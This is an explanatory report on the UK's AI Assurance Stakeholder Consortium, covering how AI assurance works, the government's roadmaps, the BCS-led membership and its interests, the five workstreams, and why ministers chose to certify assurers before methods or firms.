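# The UK's AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

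## What AI assurance is and why the government wanted a profession for it

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium is a group of organisations formed to lay the foundations of a new profession, whose practitioners would check whether AI systems are trustworthy, much as auditors check company accounts. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran AI policy, set up the consortium in June 2026 and gave it a year for the first stage of its work. BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, leads the group. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, the consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow as more firms adopt it.

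AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. This definition comes from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research and advocacy bodies outside government, uses it word for word. The term "assurance" began in accountancy and spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management.

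### Measuring, evaluating and communicating

An assurer measures a system by gathering data on how it behaves and documents that describe its design and management. The assurer then evaluates the system by comparing those findings with a benchmark, such as a published standard or a regulator's guideline, and judging the risks. Finally, the assurer has to communicate the result to the people who need it, in a report, on a dashboard or perhaps one day as a certificate.

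*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that later became part of DSIT, explains why communication is part of the job. Buyers who cannot tell a good system from a bad one have an information problem, and they still have a communication problem if they receive a sound technical report but cannot follow it. Solving both gives what officials call justified trust, meaning trust at the level that the evidence supports. An honest check should lower confidence in a poor system, although ministers mostly write about assurance as a way to raise confidence.

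Assurers have a range of techniques, many of which DSIT illustrates with case studies in DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*. The main ones are these:

- An *audit* is a structured examination of a system, or of the processes around it, against stated criteria. A bias audit looks for unfair patterns in the data or the results, and a compliance audit checks whether an organisation follows the law or its own policies.
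- An *impact assessment* is an attempt to anticipate a system's effects on equality, privacy, the environment and so on, usually before anyone uses it.
- *Red teaming* is deliberate attack, in which testers try to provoke the system into harmful outputs.
- *Performance testing* compares the system's results with numerical targets that someone set in advance.
- *Conformity assessment* establishes whether a product meets specified requirements, normally before it goes on sale. It can include testing, inspection and certification.

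British businesses know some AI assurance techniques far better than others. In research for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), 94% were familiar with performance testing, 94% with compliance audits, 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming.

### An employer buys a CV-screening system

An employer that receives more job applications than its staff can read might want to buy an AI system that scores applicants' CVs. The supplier promises that the system picks out good candidates and treats different groups fairly, and the employer wants proof of both.

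Claims about performance are harder to check. The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) gives a simpler case, where a supplier of interview transcription software claims 97% accuracy for native English speakers. The buyer asks for a test on recordings that also include non-native speakers. The software scores 95%, above the buyer's human benchmark of 90%, and the purchase goes ahead. This test works because anyone can compare a transcript with the recording. A CV score can't be checked this way, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

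To check for fairness, the employer can ask for a bias audit. In an example from the official guidance, the buyer of a CV-screening system asks the supplier for evidence of an audit. The auditor has compared the system's performance by sex, ethnicity, age and disability, and the supplier discloses that the results suggest disabled or neurodivergent applicants may be at a disadvantage. The buyer goes ahead, but sends applicants who declare a disability to a human reviewer, tells all applicants about that route, and gets the supplier to repeat the audit every six months.

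Assurance was useful here because the buyer learned of a defect and changed its process. But the remedy is fragile, because applicants who prefer not to declare a disability still get a score from the system the audit found defective. It also depends on the supplier disclosing an unwelcome result when doing so could lose it a sale.

So it matters who does the checking. A supplier that audits its own system, which is called first-party assurance, knows the system well but has an interest in the result. The supplier could instead pay an outside firm, or the check could be done by someone who has no contract with the supplier, such as an auditor appointed by a public body. Groves and colleagues call the paid firm a second party and reserve "third party" for checkers with no contract with the organisation under examination. The government's documents, including those that led to the Consortium,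 call any outside provider a third party.

An example in the government's introductory guide shows how broad this usage is. A company has built its own system for sifting candidates. A "third-party auditor" agrees the scope of an audit with the company's staff, asks for data and access, and finds that the model favours applicants from a certain area. This could discriminate, because home address can stand in for ethnicity, age or disability. The auditor then helps the developers fix the problem. Groves and colleagues would class that auditor as a second party. If the same auditor did the next audit, it would also be checking changes it had helped to make.

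The stricter definition also has problems, and its proponents admit that the distinction is unclear in practice. If the employer hires the auditor, rather than the supplier, the auditor has no contract with the supplier and so is a third party, even in the strict sense, when it audits the system. But if the audit also covers how the employer's recruiters use the scores, the auditor is examining its own client.

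### Who checks the checkers

CDEI observed in its blog post *Helping recruiters to innovate responsibly with data driven tools* (2021) that recruitment teams often lack the specialist knowledge to assess new technology, so it wanted recruitment tools to be independently validated. But an employer that insists on an outside audit has to tell a good auditor from a bad one, and a team that cannot assess the tool will struggle to assess the auditor as well.

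Older industries have several ways to deal with this, and their names are easy to mix up.

A standard is a document that sets out how to do something. A recognised body approves it once the experts involved have reached consensus. For a bias audit, standards can define "bias" and specify how to measure it, what management processes an organisation should have, and how much bias is acceptable. The UK government writes in its guide that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The British Standards Institution (BSI) is the UK's national standards body.

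Professional certification recognises that a person has shown competence, usually after training and an examination. Professional registration places a person on a list after an authority has assessed their existing skills and experience against a professional standard. Regulated professions such as dentistry and law require their members to meet such standards.

Accreditation is formal confirmation that an organisation is competent and impartial when it tests, inspects or certifies. In the UK, the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) grants it. Process certification covers methods, and would give the employer confirmation that an auditor's procedure, such as one for detecting bias, is sound whoever carries it out.

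A single audit of the CV-screening system could involve all of these. The auditor might hold a certificate and appear on a register, and her method might follow a standard and carry a quality mark from a body that UKAS has accredited. Yet none of this would certify the screening system itself. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which promised the Consortium, put the certification of AI products out of scope. The employer would have more reason to trust the auditor, but would still depend on her report for everything it knew about the product.

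### From the 2021 roadmap to the 2025 roadmap

The idea of an AI assurance profession is several years older than the Consortium. In its December 2021 roadmap, CDEI envisaged a "thriving and effective" assurance industry within five years, by December 2026. It named six areas that needed work: demand for assurance, a competitive market to supply it, standards, professionalisation, regulation and independent research. It argued for professionalisation because customers need a way to judge assurance services, which accreditation or a chartered profession provides in other fields. CDEI thought it was too early to say which would suit AI, and asked professional and accreditation bodies to work out the routes to professionalisation together.

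More than two years later, in February 2024, the UK government noted in its guide that there was still no chartered professional body focused on AI assurance. It pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which oversees professional standards in cyber security, as a possible model.

DSIT's market report followed in November 2024. It drew on an economic analysis, a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews with senior executives and focus groups with 35 members of the public. DSIT concluded that both demand for assurance and its supply were below their potential. On the demand side, many firms did not understand the risks of AI, the rules that already applied to them or how assurance could help with either. Only 44% of survey respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. On the supply side, outside providers had too little access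 to information about new models, and buyers had few ways to judge the quality of what providers sold.

Focus group participants looked for shortcuts, such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a quality mark, and wanted to know how assurance works only where the stakes were high. Thirty-five people are a weak basis for policy, but the finding is plausible, and it matters to the case for a profession because a professional title is also a shortcut. The title's value depends on how well it indicates competence, since one that is easy to get would raise trust without justifying it.

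The market report also promised a roadmap for third-party assurance. Before the roadmap appeared, the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, which aimed to promote growth by increasing the use of AI across the economy. The AI minister, Feryal Clark, explained in a written statement, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (UK Parliament, 2025), that the roadmap built on the plan's commitments to support assurance. Assurance had thus become part of a plan to get more people using AI. CDEI had also linked assurance to wider AI use in 2021, but it had given equal weight to the harm that firms cause when they adopt AI systems without knowing whether those systems are trustworthy.

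In its roadmap of 3 September 2025, DSIT identified four barriers in the market for outside assurance and matched each with an action.

| Barrier | The difficulty | The government's action |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Buyers cannot easily tell good services from poor ones, and technical standards are still developing | Convene a consortium to work towards a profession, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics |
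| Skills | Providers struggle to find people who combine technical, legal and governance knowledge, and nobody has settled which combination the work needs | Develop a skills and competencies framework with the consortium |
| Information access | Firms hesitate to show outsiders their data, models and documents | Have the consortium map what information each type of assurance requires |
| Innovation | AI is changing quickly, while joint research has few forums and investment has weak incentives | Set up an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund |

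Certificates in AI assurance skills already existed, but DSIT found their quality hard to judge, and none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. DSIT also cited an estimate by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. To improve quality, DSIT considered certifying assurance methods and accrediting firms, but it judged the market too immature for either and chose to start with the people who do the work.

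The government assigned three of the four actions to the Consortium. Only the fourth, the fund, had a sum of money attached. The actions also depend on each other. Even a skilled auditor with an excellent code of ethics can do little for the employer if the supplier of the CV-screening system will not let her see how it scores people.

### Regulation without a general AI law

None of the listed actions requires anyone to buy assurance, which reflects the UK's general approach to AI. In a March 2023 white paper, the government at the time set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. It left existing regulators to apply them, each in its own field.

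Several older laws therefore already cover the employer's purchase. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination against applicants and requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people. Data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office enforces, requires a formal assessment of the risks to applicants' personal data. But the employer can carry out that assessment itself, and in its recruitment guidance the UK government only suggests that buyers consider a bias audit. An employer could therefore meet all these requirements without hiring an outside assurer.

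Ministers at one point planned to go further, at least for the most powerful systems. In November 2024, DSIT still expected binding requirements on the handful of companies that develop them, but by July 2025 Groves and colleagues described the proposed AI bill as "on uncertain footing".

It has not arrived since. In September 2026, a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for comprehensive AI legislation. The government replied on 20 November and stressed the role of existing specialist regulators.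 On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that agreement on common international principles should come before further national law. As of 2 December there was no timetable for an AI bill, as reported in Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). That would be a considerable change, because the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most advanced models, has no legal power to make companies share them and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance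 Approach Needs a Second Act*. But the clause would still be some way short of a general AI law, and Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider challenges of AI.

The absence of such a law affects the profession's prospects. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance, and they saw regulation as a significant driver of professionalisation. With governments favouring deregulation, the interviewees looked to market forces as the other source of demand. The UK is relying on those forces to lead enough firms to pay for checks that the law does not require, but 15 interviews cannot show how strong the forces are.

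DSIT, the department that wanted an AI assurance profession, is no longer in charge of AI policy. In July 2026, a month after the Consortium's launch, the government announced that it would divide DSIT's functions among other departments. AI strategy and AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. The announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), did not specify which department would take over AI assurance.

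## The Consortium's members, remit and progress

The government launched the Consortium on 8 June 2026, the day of its first AI Adoption Summit, which brought ministers together with technology companies, trade unions and business leaders. The main announcement was a package of more than £200 million to get British firms using AI. According to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, the money would help make the UK the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. About half, £100 million, would expand Bridge AI, a scheme that matches British companies with British AI suppliers. A further £53 million would go to other adoption and innovation schemes. Each AI Growth Zone, an area the government has picked for AI data centres, would get £5 million for local businesses and training.

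The notes to editors covered the Consortium in three sentences, after a long list of companies' own plans, and gave no sum of money for it. Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI at DSIT, gave assurance more weight in a statement that BCS published the same day, calling it "a massive part of our efforts to put AI to work". Bridge AI, which is part of the package, does include help with assurance, but the government did not say how much of the £100 million would go to that help.

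### Who sits on it

In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT promised a group "led by a nominated partner" but did not name the partner. That partner is BCS, the professional body for people who work in computing. The Consortium's chair is Emma McGuigan, a technologist and BCS fellow, and its vice-chair is Sharron Gunn, BCS's chief executive.

The core group consists of six organisations and two individuals:

- BCS
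- UKAS
- BSI
- the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute
- the Chartered Quality Institute (CQI), a professional body for quality managers
- the Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body that co-published *Going pro?*
- Adam Leon Smith, an independent expert
- Professor Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, also as an independent expert

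UKAS, BSI and NPL are part of what officials call the quality infrastructure, the national bodies for accreditation, standards and measurement that other industries already rely on. DSIT had said in the roadmap that the consortium would include both quality infrastructure bodies and professional bodies.

Beyond its core group, the Consortium has "a range of Observers" and an Industry Advisory Group led by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. techUK describes its job in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) as connecting the companies that build assurance tools with the buyers that use AI at scale. BCS has not named the observers or the advisory group's members.

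No AI developer, regulator or specialist AI assurance firm is a core member, though some may be observers. AISI is not a core member either, although techUK expects it and NPL to lead the roadmap's work on measurement and innovation. No core member directly represents people subject to AI decisions, such as job applicants rejected by a CV-screening system. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, comes closest.

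### Five workstreams

BCS has divided the Consortium's first year of work into five streams, each with something to deliver.

| Workstream | What it has to work out | First-year deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | What assurers need to know and be able to do, and how people could move in from fields such as cyber security, data science and internal audit | A skills and competencies framework |
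| Code of ethics and registration | How assurers should behave, stay independent and answer for their work, and how they could show that they follow the code | A voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registration and recognition |
| Information access | What information each type of assurance requires, and what stops assurers from getting it | A set of information access requirements |
| Data standards and international interoperability | Which data standards assurance depends on, and how the UK's approach fits with those of the EU, the US and others | Recommendations on adopting data standards, and on making the skills framework and professional standards work abroad |
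| Building the profession | How the profession could grow, whether to certify or register its members, and how to treat assurers who work inside the firms they check | A vision paper, with recommendations on adoption, growth and further professionalisation |

The first three streams should produce documents that assurers and their clients can use. The other two end in recommendations, and BCS does not say who would have to respond to them.

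The remit has grown since the roadmap. DSIT had expected work on a certification or registration scheme to begin only once the code, the framework and the map of information needs existed. Before the launch, BCS listed the same three products as the core of the first year's work, with data standards and the profession's future as further subjects to examine. By the time BCS published the five workstreams, the first-year deliverables included a registration process as well as the code.

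This schedule is tight because anyone who registers assurers needs a standard to assess them against, and the obvious one, the skills framework, is due in the same year. The Consortium could meet its target by describing how registration would work and leaving the register itself for later. Employers might then still be unable to look up an auditor in the summer of 2027.

### No published budget or rules

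Neither BCS nor the government has announced any legal powers for the Consortium. It cannot require an assurer to register, or require the supplier of a CV-screening system to give an auditor access to it. DSIT has committed only to "explore levers" later for getting firms to follow any resulting guidelines on information access.

As of early December 2026, the Consortium also appears to have no published budget, terms of reference or minutes. The AI Assurance Innovation Fund does not pay for it. The members may be covering the cost themselves, largely in staff time, or the government may be contributing. The source of funding matters because a group that depends on its members' voluntary contributions will tend to do most where those members have most to gain.

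Other public bodies have been more open about similar groups. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025) gives the terms of reference for a panel that advised another part of DSIT. The Bank of England has published terms for its AI Consortium. Under those terms, the co-chairs and deputy chair set the strategy and consider members' comments on summaries of the discussions. Observers do not help set agendas and may join a discussion only if the co-chairs invite them.

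Without a document like that, an outsider cannot tell what the Consortium's unnamed observers may do, how the core members settle disagreements, or whether the government could overrule BCS. The Consortium may well have such rules but not have published them. It is also unclear whether members must declare their commercial interests, and several have interests that bear directly on the work.

### What the members stand to gain

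BCS wanted registration long before it led the Consortium. Its policy recommendations on responsible AI ask the government to require AI practitioners to register professionally, ideally with chartered status. BCS already runs its own registers, and one of its registrations, Chartered IT Professional, now recognises expertise in AI, according to its *Advancing standards, skills and careers across the AI community*. When the roadmap came out, BCS welcomed it as a reflection of its members' "long-standing recommendations". BCS now leads the group carrying out the policy it argued for, and would be an obvious candidate to run the resulting register, though nobody has announced who will.

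BCS's evidence of demand comes from a similar source, a survey of its own members. Its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in Edinburgh on 24 September that four out of five members wanted recognised ethics training or certification in AI, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*. She also described organisations as "desperate for assurance". The survey doesn't support that claim, because it asked people who might hold a certificate, not the organisations that might hire them. It also concerned AI ethics in general. Many computing professionals probably would like a credential, but the survey doesn't show whether an employer would pay more for an auditor who had one.

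BSI already sells an Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service, which examines a system's algorithms, models and data to verify that the system performs as intended. DSIT presented this service in the roadmap as an example of assurance based on technical standards. At the launch, BSI's chief executive, Susan Taylor Martin, said that BSI was joining the Consortium to build the skills framework. BSI will therefore help decide what makes an assurer competent while competing with other firms that employ assurers. If the framework matched BSI's existing practices, BSI would have to change less than its rivals would.

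UKAS has a milder interest. It does not audit AI systems, but by the time of the roadmap it was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. UKAS will have more to accredit if the new profession ends up with accredited certificates.

Specialists also tend to believe in their own field, whether or not it pays. At the launch, CQI's chief executive, Vince Desmond, wanted AI assurance "anchored in established quality management principles". Peter Thompson of NPL wanted it grounded in rigorous measurement, and Taylor Martin favoured international standards. Each of them may be right, but the profession will probably end up with a requirement from every member's field, and no member has much reason to ask whether an assurer needs them all. Small assurance firms would find those requirements hardest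 to afford, and they have no seat in the core group.

BCS expects the Consortium to "advocate for" the profession as well as design it. These roles can conflict, because someone recruiting for a new profession wants many people to qualify quickly, while an employer choosing an auditor needs a title that weak candidates cannot get.

techUK's position is different again, because it speaks for companies that build, buy and deploy AI as well as for companies that check it. Sue Daley, its director of tech and innovation, said at the launch that the advisory group would keep the code, the skills framework and the information access work "grounded in how industry operates today". For the skills framework, that is sensible. For information access it is more awkward, since firms' reluctance to share information is part of how industry operates today. An association whose members include AI suppliers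 will be advising on what an auditor should be able to ask a supplier for.

Existing bodies of this kind usually build professions. The people who know how to write a standard, run a register or accredit a certifier mostly work for organisations that do these things for a living, and a group that excluded them would avoid conflicts of interest but have very little expertise. BCS adds that AI assurance cuts across several professions, so somebody has to bring them together. In her speech, Logan compared assurers with doctors, lawyers, architects and engineers, whose qualifications and codes emerged because society learned what happens when nobody tests expertise. The comparison with doctors is a little generous to the Consortium, since an assurer who leaves a voluntary register can carry on working, while a doctor who is struck off loses the right to practise.

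The core group also has members with less commercial interest in the profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute has no certification business, and Lara Groves, lead author of *Going pro?*, spoke for it at the launch. She expected a professionalised sector to help deliver "responsible AI outcomes in the public interest". The institute's presence is a real safeguard, but it is one of the few organisations to have studied this profession closely from outside, and it will find it harder to act as an independent critic now that it is helping to build the profession.

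The two independent experts are less detached from BCS, which leads the group, than their label suggests. Smith is a fellow of BCS and Hall a distinguished fellow. A fellowship recognises professional standing and is not a job, so it does not make either of them BCS's representative. The chair and vice-chair also belong to BCS.

No published critic appears to have made this argument about the Consortium, and Computer Weekly did not raise it when reporting the launch. The argument is based on what the members do and sell, and there is no sign that any of them has behaved improperly. The Consortium would resolve most of the concern if it published its members' interests and let somebody other than BCS decide who runs the register.

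### Progress to December 2026

Little has been published about the Consortium's first six months, and most of it comes from participants. techUK arranged a meeting in London for the afternoon of 28 September to review the roadmap a year after its publication. The advance notice, techUK's *One year on* (2026), said work was under way on the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs. Attendees were to test the "emerging" framework against practitioners' experience, which suggests that at least a partial draft existed by then. The agenda also covered a route to professional certification that would start with AI auditing, and the remaining "sticking points" over information sharing. No account of the meeting's conclusions seems to have appeared.

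In the same notice, techUK said the sector lacked an agreed competency framework, clear career paths and a professional body to uphold standards. It had given much the same list in June. The repetition confirms that none of these problems had been fixed. Three months is too short to fix any of them, though, so the repetition is weak evidence of how hard the Consortium was working.

In the latest report, dated 30 November, Buckley (2026) called delivery of the roadmap "well underway" and credited the Consortium with driving work on the profession. The report, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, comes from inside the project, as Tess Buckley manages the AI assurance programme at techUK, a delivery partner for the roadmap. Her summary of techUK's paper also asks the government to support "flexible certification pathways" for people who work on responsible AI, while the Consortium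 is still considering whether to certify assurers.

As of early December, the Consortium appears not to have published any draft deliverables or opened a public consultation. The deliverables are not due until the end of the first year. But assurers and their clients will need to see drafts early in the new year if they are to comment on a code or a framework before the summer of 2027.

### A new Prime Minister and no named sponsor

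The new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who had succeeded fellow Labour politician Keir Starmer, broke up DSIT when he appointed his cabinet on 20 July 2026, six weeks after the launch. The department's science and innovation work went to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported that universities and technology organisations had criticised the merger when details first emerged. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* quoted the government's reason, that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong where they can do most for growth.

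The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, lost her job in the reshuffle, but Narayan was promoted to Minister of State for AI, with the right to attend cabinet. His promotion helps the Consortium, because he had backed it since before it was set up. In a written answer about consumer protection in March, he cited the plan to convene it as one way the government was supporting assurance (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

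Narayan now works for two departments, however, and it is not clear which is responsible for the Consortium. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists his duties as AI policy and the adoption of AI across the economy for the business department, and AI strategy, AISI and the public sector's use of AI for the Cabinet Office. Neither list mentions assurance. The business department seems more likely to be responsible, since ministers have treated assurance as a way to get more firms using AI.

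BCS did not know where the Consortium would sit either. In the week of the reshuffle, its head of policy development, Claire Penketh, wrote that BCS was "awaiting official confirmation". No confirmation seems to have followed. When techUK advertised its September meeting, it still described the Consortium as "supported by DSIT", which no longer existed. There is also some doubt about when the Consortium's first year began, because Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* dated the launch to the week of the reshuffle in July. If she meant that the group was only starting work then, its first year may run into July 2027.

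Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued in November that AISI should anchor the UK's assurance industry by helping companies become trusted providers, and that no other public body was better placed. They accept that ministers would first have to widen AISI's mandate, which now covers security research. AISI answers to the Cabinet Office, so widening its mandate would shift responsibility for assurance towards that department.

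BCS and its partners can write a code of ethics without a sponsoring department, but they will need one afterwards. DSIT had planned to review available training courses once the skills framework was complete, and then decide whether to invest in more. It had also promised to look for ways to get firms to share information with assurers. Someone now needs to take responsibility for both tasks and for deciding whether the Consortium continues after its first year.

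## Why the government chose to certify people before methods or firms

In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering the people who do the work, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. DSIT chose to start with people, which is why the Consortium is writing a code and a skills framework for individual assurers.

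| Route | Subject of the assessment | Assessor | Yardstick | What the employer would learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification | A person, usually after training | A certification or professional body | The scheme's syllabus and examination | The auditor has shown that she knows the subject |
| Professional registration | A person's existing skills and experience | An authority for the profession | A professional standard | The authority judged her record good enough |
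| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | A certification body | A technical standard for that method | The procedure is sound, whoever carries it out |
| Accreditation | An organisation that tests, inspects or certifies | UKAS | An international standard for such organisations | The firm is competent and impartial within the scope of its accreditation |

Suppose the supplier of the CV-screening system gives the employer a bias audit. If the auditor is on a register, the employer knows that somebody has looked at her training and past work, but does not know how she carried out this audit.

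If an auditor's method is certified, an employer knows that another auditor who followed it on the same data should get much the same result. Audits from two competing suppliers would then be comparable, which may be more useful to a buyer choosing between products than the auditor's CV. But a procedure can give consistent results even if it measures the wrong thing.

The employer would learn from accreditation how the firm behaves as a business, which the other marks mostly don't cover. But the individual auditor might still be new to the job.

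### The government's reasons

Standards for performance testing, bias audits, risk assessment and AI cyber security already existed when DSIT wrote the roadmap, but many were new and few firms had adopted them. DSIT feared that certifying methods at that stage would imply a consensus that did not exist. It gave the example of BSI's algorithm auditing service, which draws on ISO/IEC 24027, a document on measuring bias, and suggested that a certificate based on it might one day build trust. But ISO/IEC 24027 was published in 2021 as a technical report, which gives information and sets no requirements, so somebody would have to write the requirements before anyone could certify an audit against them.

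DSIT also pointed out that assurance services are often bespoke. An audit of the CV-screening system might combine a statistical test, a review of the training data and interviews with recruiters. Even if each part were certified, the employer would not know whether the auditor had chosen the right parts. A firm that improved a certified method might also have to get the new version certified.

Assurance firms offer such varied services that it was hard to write general requirements all of them could meet. DSIT thought a more modest check might be feasible sooner, in which an accredited certifier would examine how a firm manages its work.

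The remaining option was to certify people. DSIT saw growing demand for professional status and had a working model in the UK Cyber Security Council. Its evidence of demand was that BCS had called for registration and that the Alliance for Data Science Professionals had developed certificates in a neighbouring field. Like BCS's survey of its own members, this is weak evidence of what buyers want.

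DSIT also judged the certification of people less strictly than the other routes. Certifying people requires a standard too, and in September 2025 nobody had settled which skills an assurer should have. DSIT accepted that creating a regulated body immediately might be premature, so it gave the Consortium a year to prepare. It could have given a similar group a year to work on methods. Immature standards are therefore a reason to go slowly on every route, and they don't favour people over methods. The bespoke nature of the work does favour people, because somebody has to decide which tests a particular system needs, and no certificate for a single test covers that decision.

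### The evidence from the Common Criteria

DSIT used the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, as an example of how slow and costly certification can be. A vendor documents its product's security features, and a laboratory checks the product against that document. According to DSIT, "a 2021 Qualtrics survey" identified the lengthy approval process, six months to a year on average, as a significant barrier to demand. DSIT also said that many firms had opted out because of the cost.

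Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) ran the survey for *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?*, using Qualtrics software to collect the answers. They took the average time from a 2020 review by Matheu and colleagues of security certification for internet-connected devices, not from their survey, which gathered opinions. About 61% of respondents agreed that evaluation took too long compared with a product's life cycle, and 54% that it cost too much for the benefits it brought. More than 250 people took part, but only about 60 answered these questions.

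Sun and colleagues cite an average cost of US$250,000 over a certificate's life, again from the 2020 review, and quote a start-up that found a price above $100,000 too expensive. In discussing cost, they don't say how many firms opted out. The scheme is probably slow and expensive, since people who know it well say so, but DSIT made the evidence sound stronger than it is.

A larger weakness of the comparison is that the Common Criteria certify products. One vendor complained that approval covers only a specific release, "which is years old by the time certification is obtained". A method for auditing bias does not go out of date with each new software release, and an assurance firm could spread the cost of certifying it over every audit that used it. The comparison would be a better argument against certifying AI products, which DSIT had already put out of scope.

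Another survey answer gives some support to certifying people first. An Australian technology company reported that newcomers to security evaluation saw no career path and wanted to leave as soon as possible, so only "a small core" remained. This is one company's view, but it suggests that even an established certification scheme can run short of people to operate it.

### Qualified people and unsound methods

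A well-qualified auditor can still use a bad method, and a statistic in the roadmap seems to show how easily this could happen. The World Privacy Forum found potentially harmful measures in 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed. Its report, *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), examined 18 tools in detail and found that seven "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three measures that academic researchers had criticised.

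Two of these measures, SHAP and LIME, explain a model's output by estimating how much each input, such as an applicant's years of experience, contributed to it. The other, the four-fifths rule, is a rule of thumb from American employment practice that treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. If the CV-screening system shortlisted 50% of men and 41% of women, the ratio would be 82% and the system would pass. With thousands of applicants, a gap that wide would be very unlikely to arise by chance. British equality law sets no such threshold, so an auditor who relied on the rule could clear a system that discriminates unlawfully.

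Kaye and Dixon counted references to these measures but did not measure harm. Singapore's AI Verify, a software toolkit for testing AI systems, has SHAP built in. But the US Government Accountability Office's framework is on the list because it mentions AI Fairness 360, a software package with a feature based on the four-fifths rule, as an example of guidance to consider. The OECD's entire catalogue of tools counts as one of the seven, although 15 of its entries involve the criticised measures.

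The sample also differs from the market DSIT was describing. DSIT used the figure to show that "not all assurance tools on the market" reduce risk effectively, but Kaye and Dixon studied tools from governments and international organisations and did not try to cover those from industry. The only British tool among the 18 was not one of the seven. Because the sample was small and not random, the percentage is almost no evidence of how often British assurers use harmful measures.

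The seven examples still show a risk in certifying people first. Governments and international bodies published these tools, so a newly certified auditor would have good reason to trust them. She could behave ethically, follow official guidance and still give the employer a misleading result. A code of ethics would not prevent this, and a skills framework would prevent it only if it required assurers to know when a common measure fails.

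However, people can still apply their skills when methods change. An auditor who understands why the four-fifths rule misleads can choose a better measure for her next job, while a certified method may keep the rule until a committee revises the standard and a certifier reassesses the firm. Because the systems change every few months, this is probably the best argument for DSIT's choice, and it is consistent with the objection that certificates are static.

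Certifying people has limits. A person's certificate also goes out of date unless the scheme requires renewal, and someone who learned to audit software that scores CVs may know little about an AI agent that interviews candidates. Two qualified auditors may also reach different verdicts on the same system because they chose different tests, and the employer would have no way to tell which was right. Certifying methods would reduce this problem, which certifying people does not address.

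### Accreditation since the roadmap

Accreditation has advanced quickly since September 2025, but for a narrower task than auditing AI systems. It concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for "AI management systems", which are the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to manage its AI. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the requirements cover leadership, risk management, operational controls and performance evaluation.

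The scheme has two layers. A certification body audits the supplier of the CV-screening system against ISO/IEC 42001 and certifies the supplier if it meets the standard. UKAS assesses the certification body against two other standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025).

To prevent conflicts of interest, one addition forbids certifiers to provide consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management to the clients they certify under ISO/IEC 42001. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from an Indian accreditation body, reproduces the clause. Assessment and consulting can be hard to tell apart in practice. LRQA, a certifier with UKAS accreditation, offers training and "gap analysis" as well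 as certification. Pointing out gaps is a form of assessment, but advising a client on how to close them would look much more like consulting. There is no sign that LRQA has broken the rule. The clause does not cover bias audits, so it would not stop the auditor in the government's introductory guide from helping developers fix their system and then auditing it again.

UKAS was still running a pilot when the roadmap came out. It reported that month that seven certifiers were close to finishing and another 12 were working through their applications. BSI received the first accreditation in November 2025, and UKAS has since ended the pilot and made the assessments part of its normal operations.

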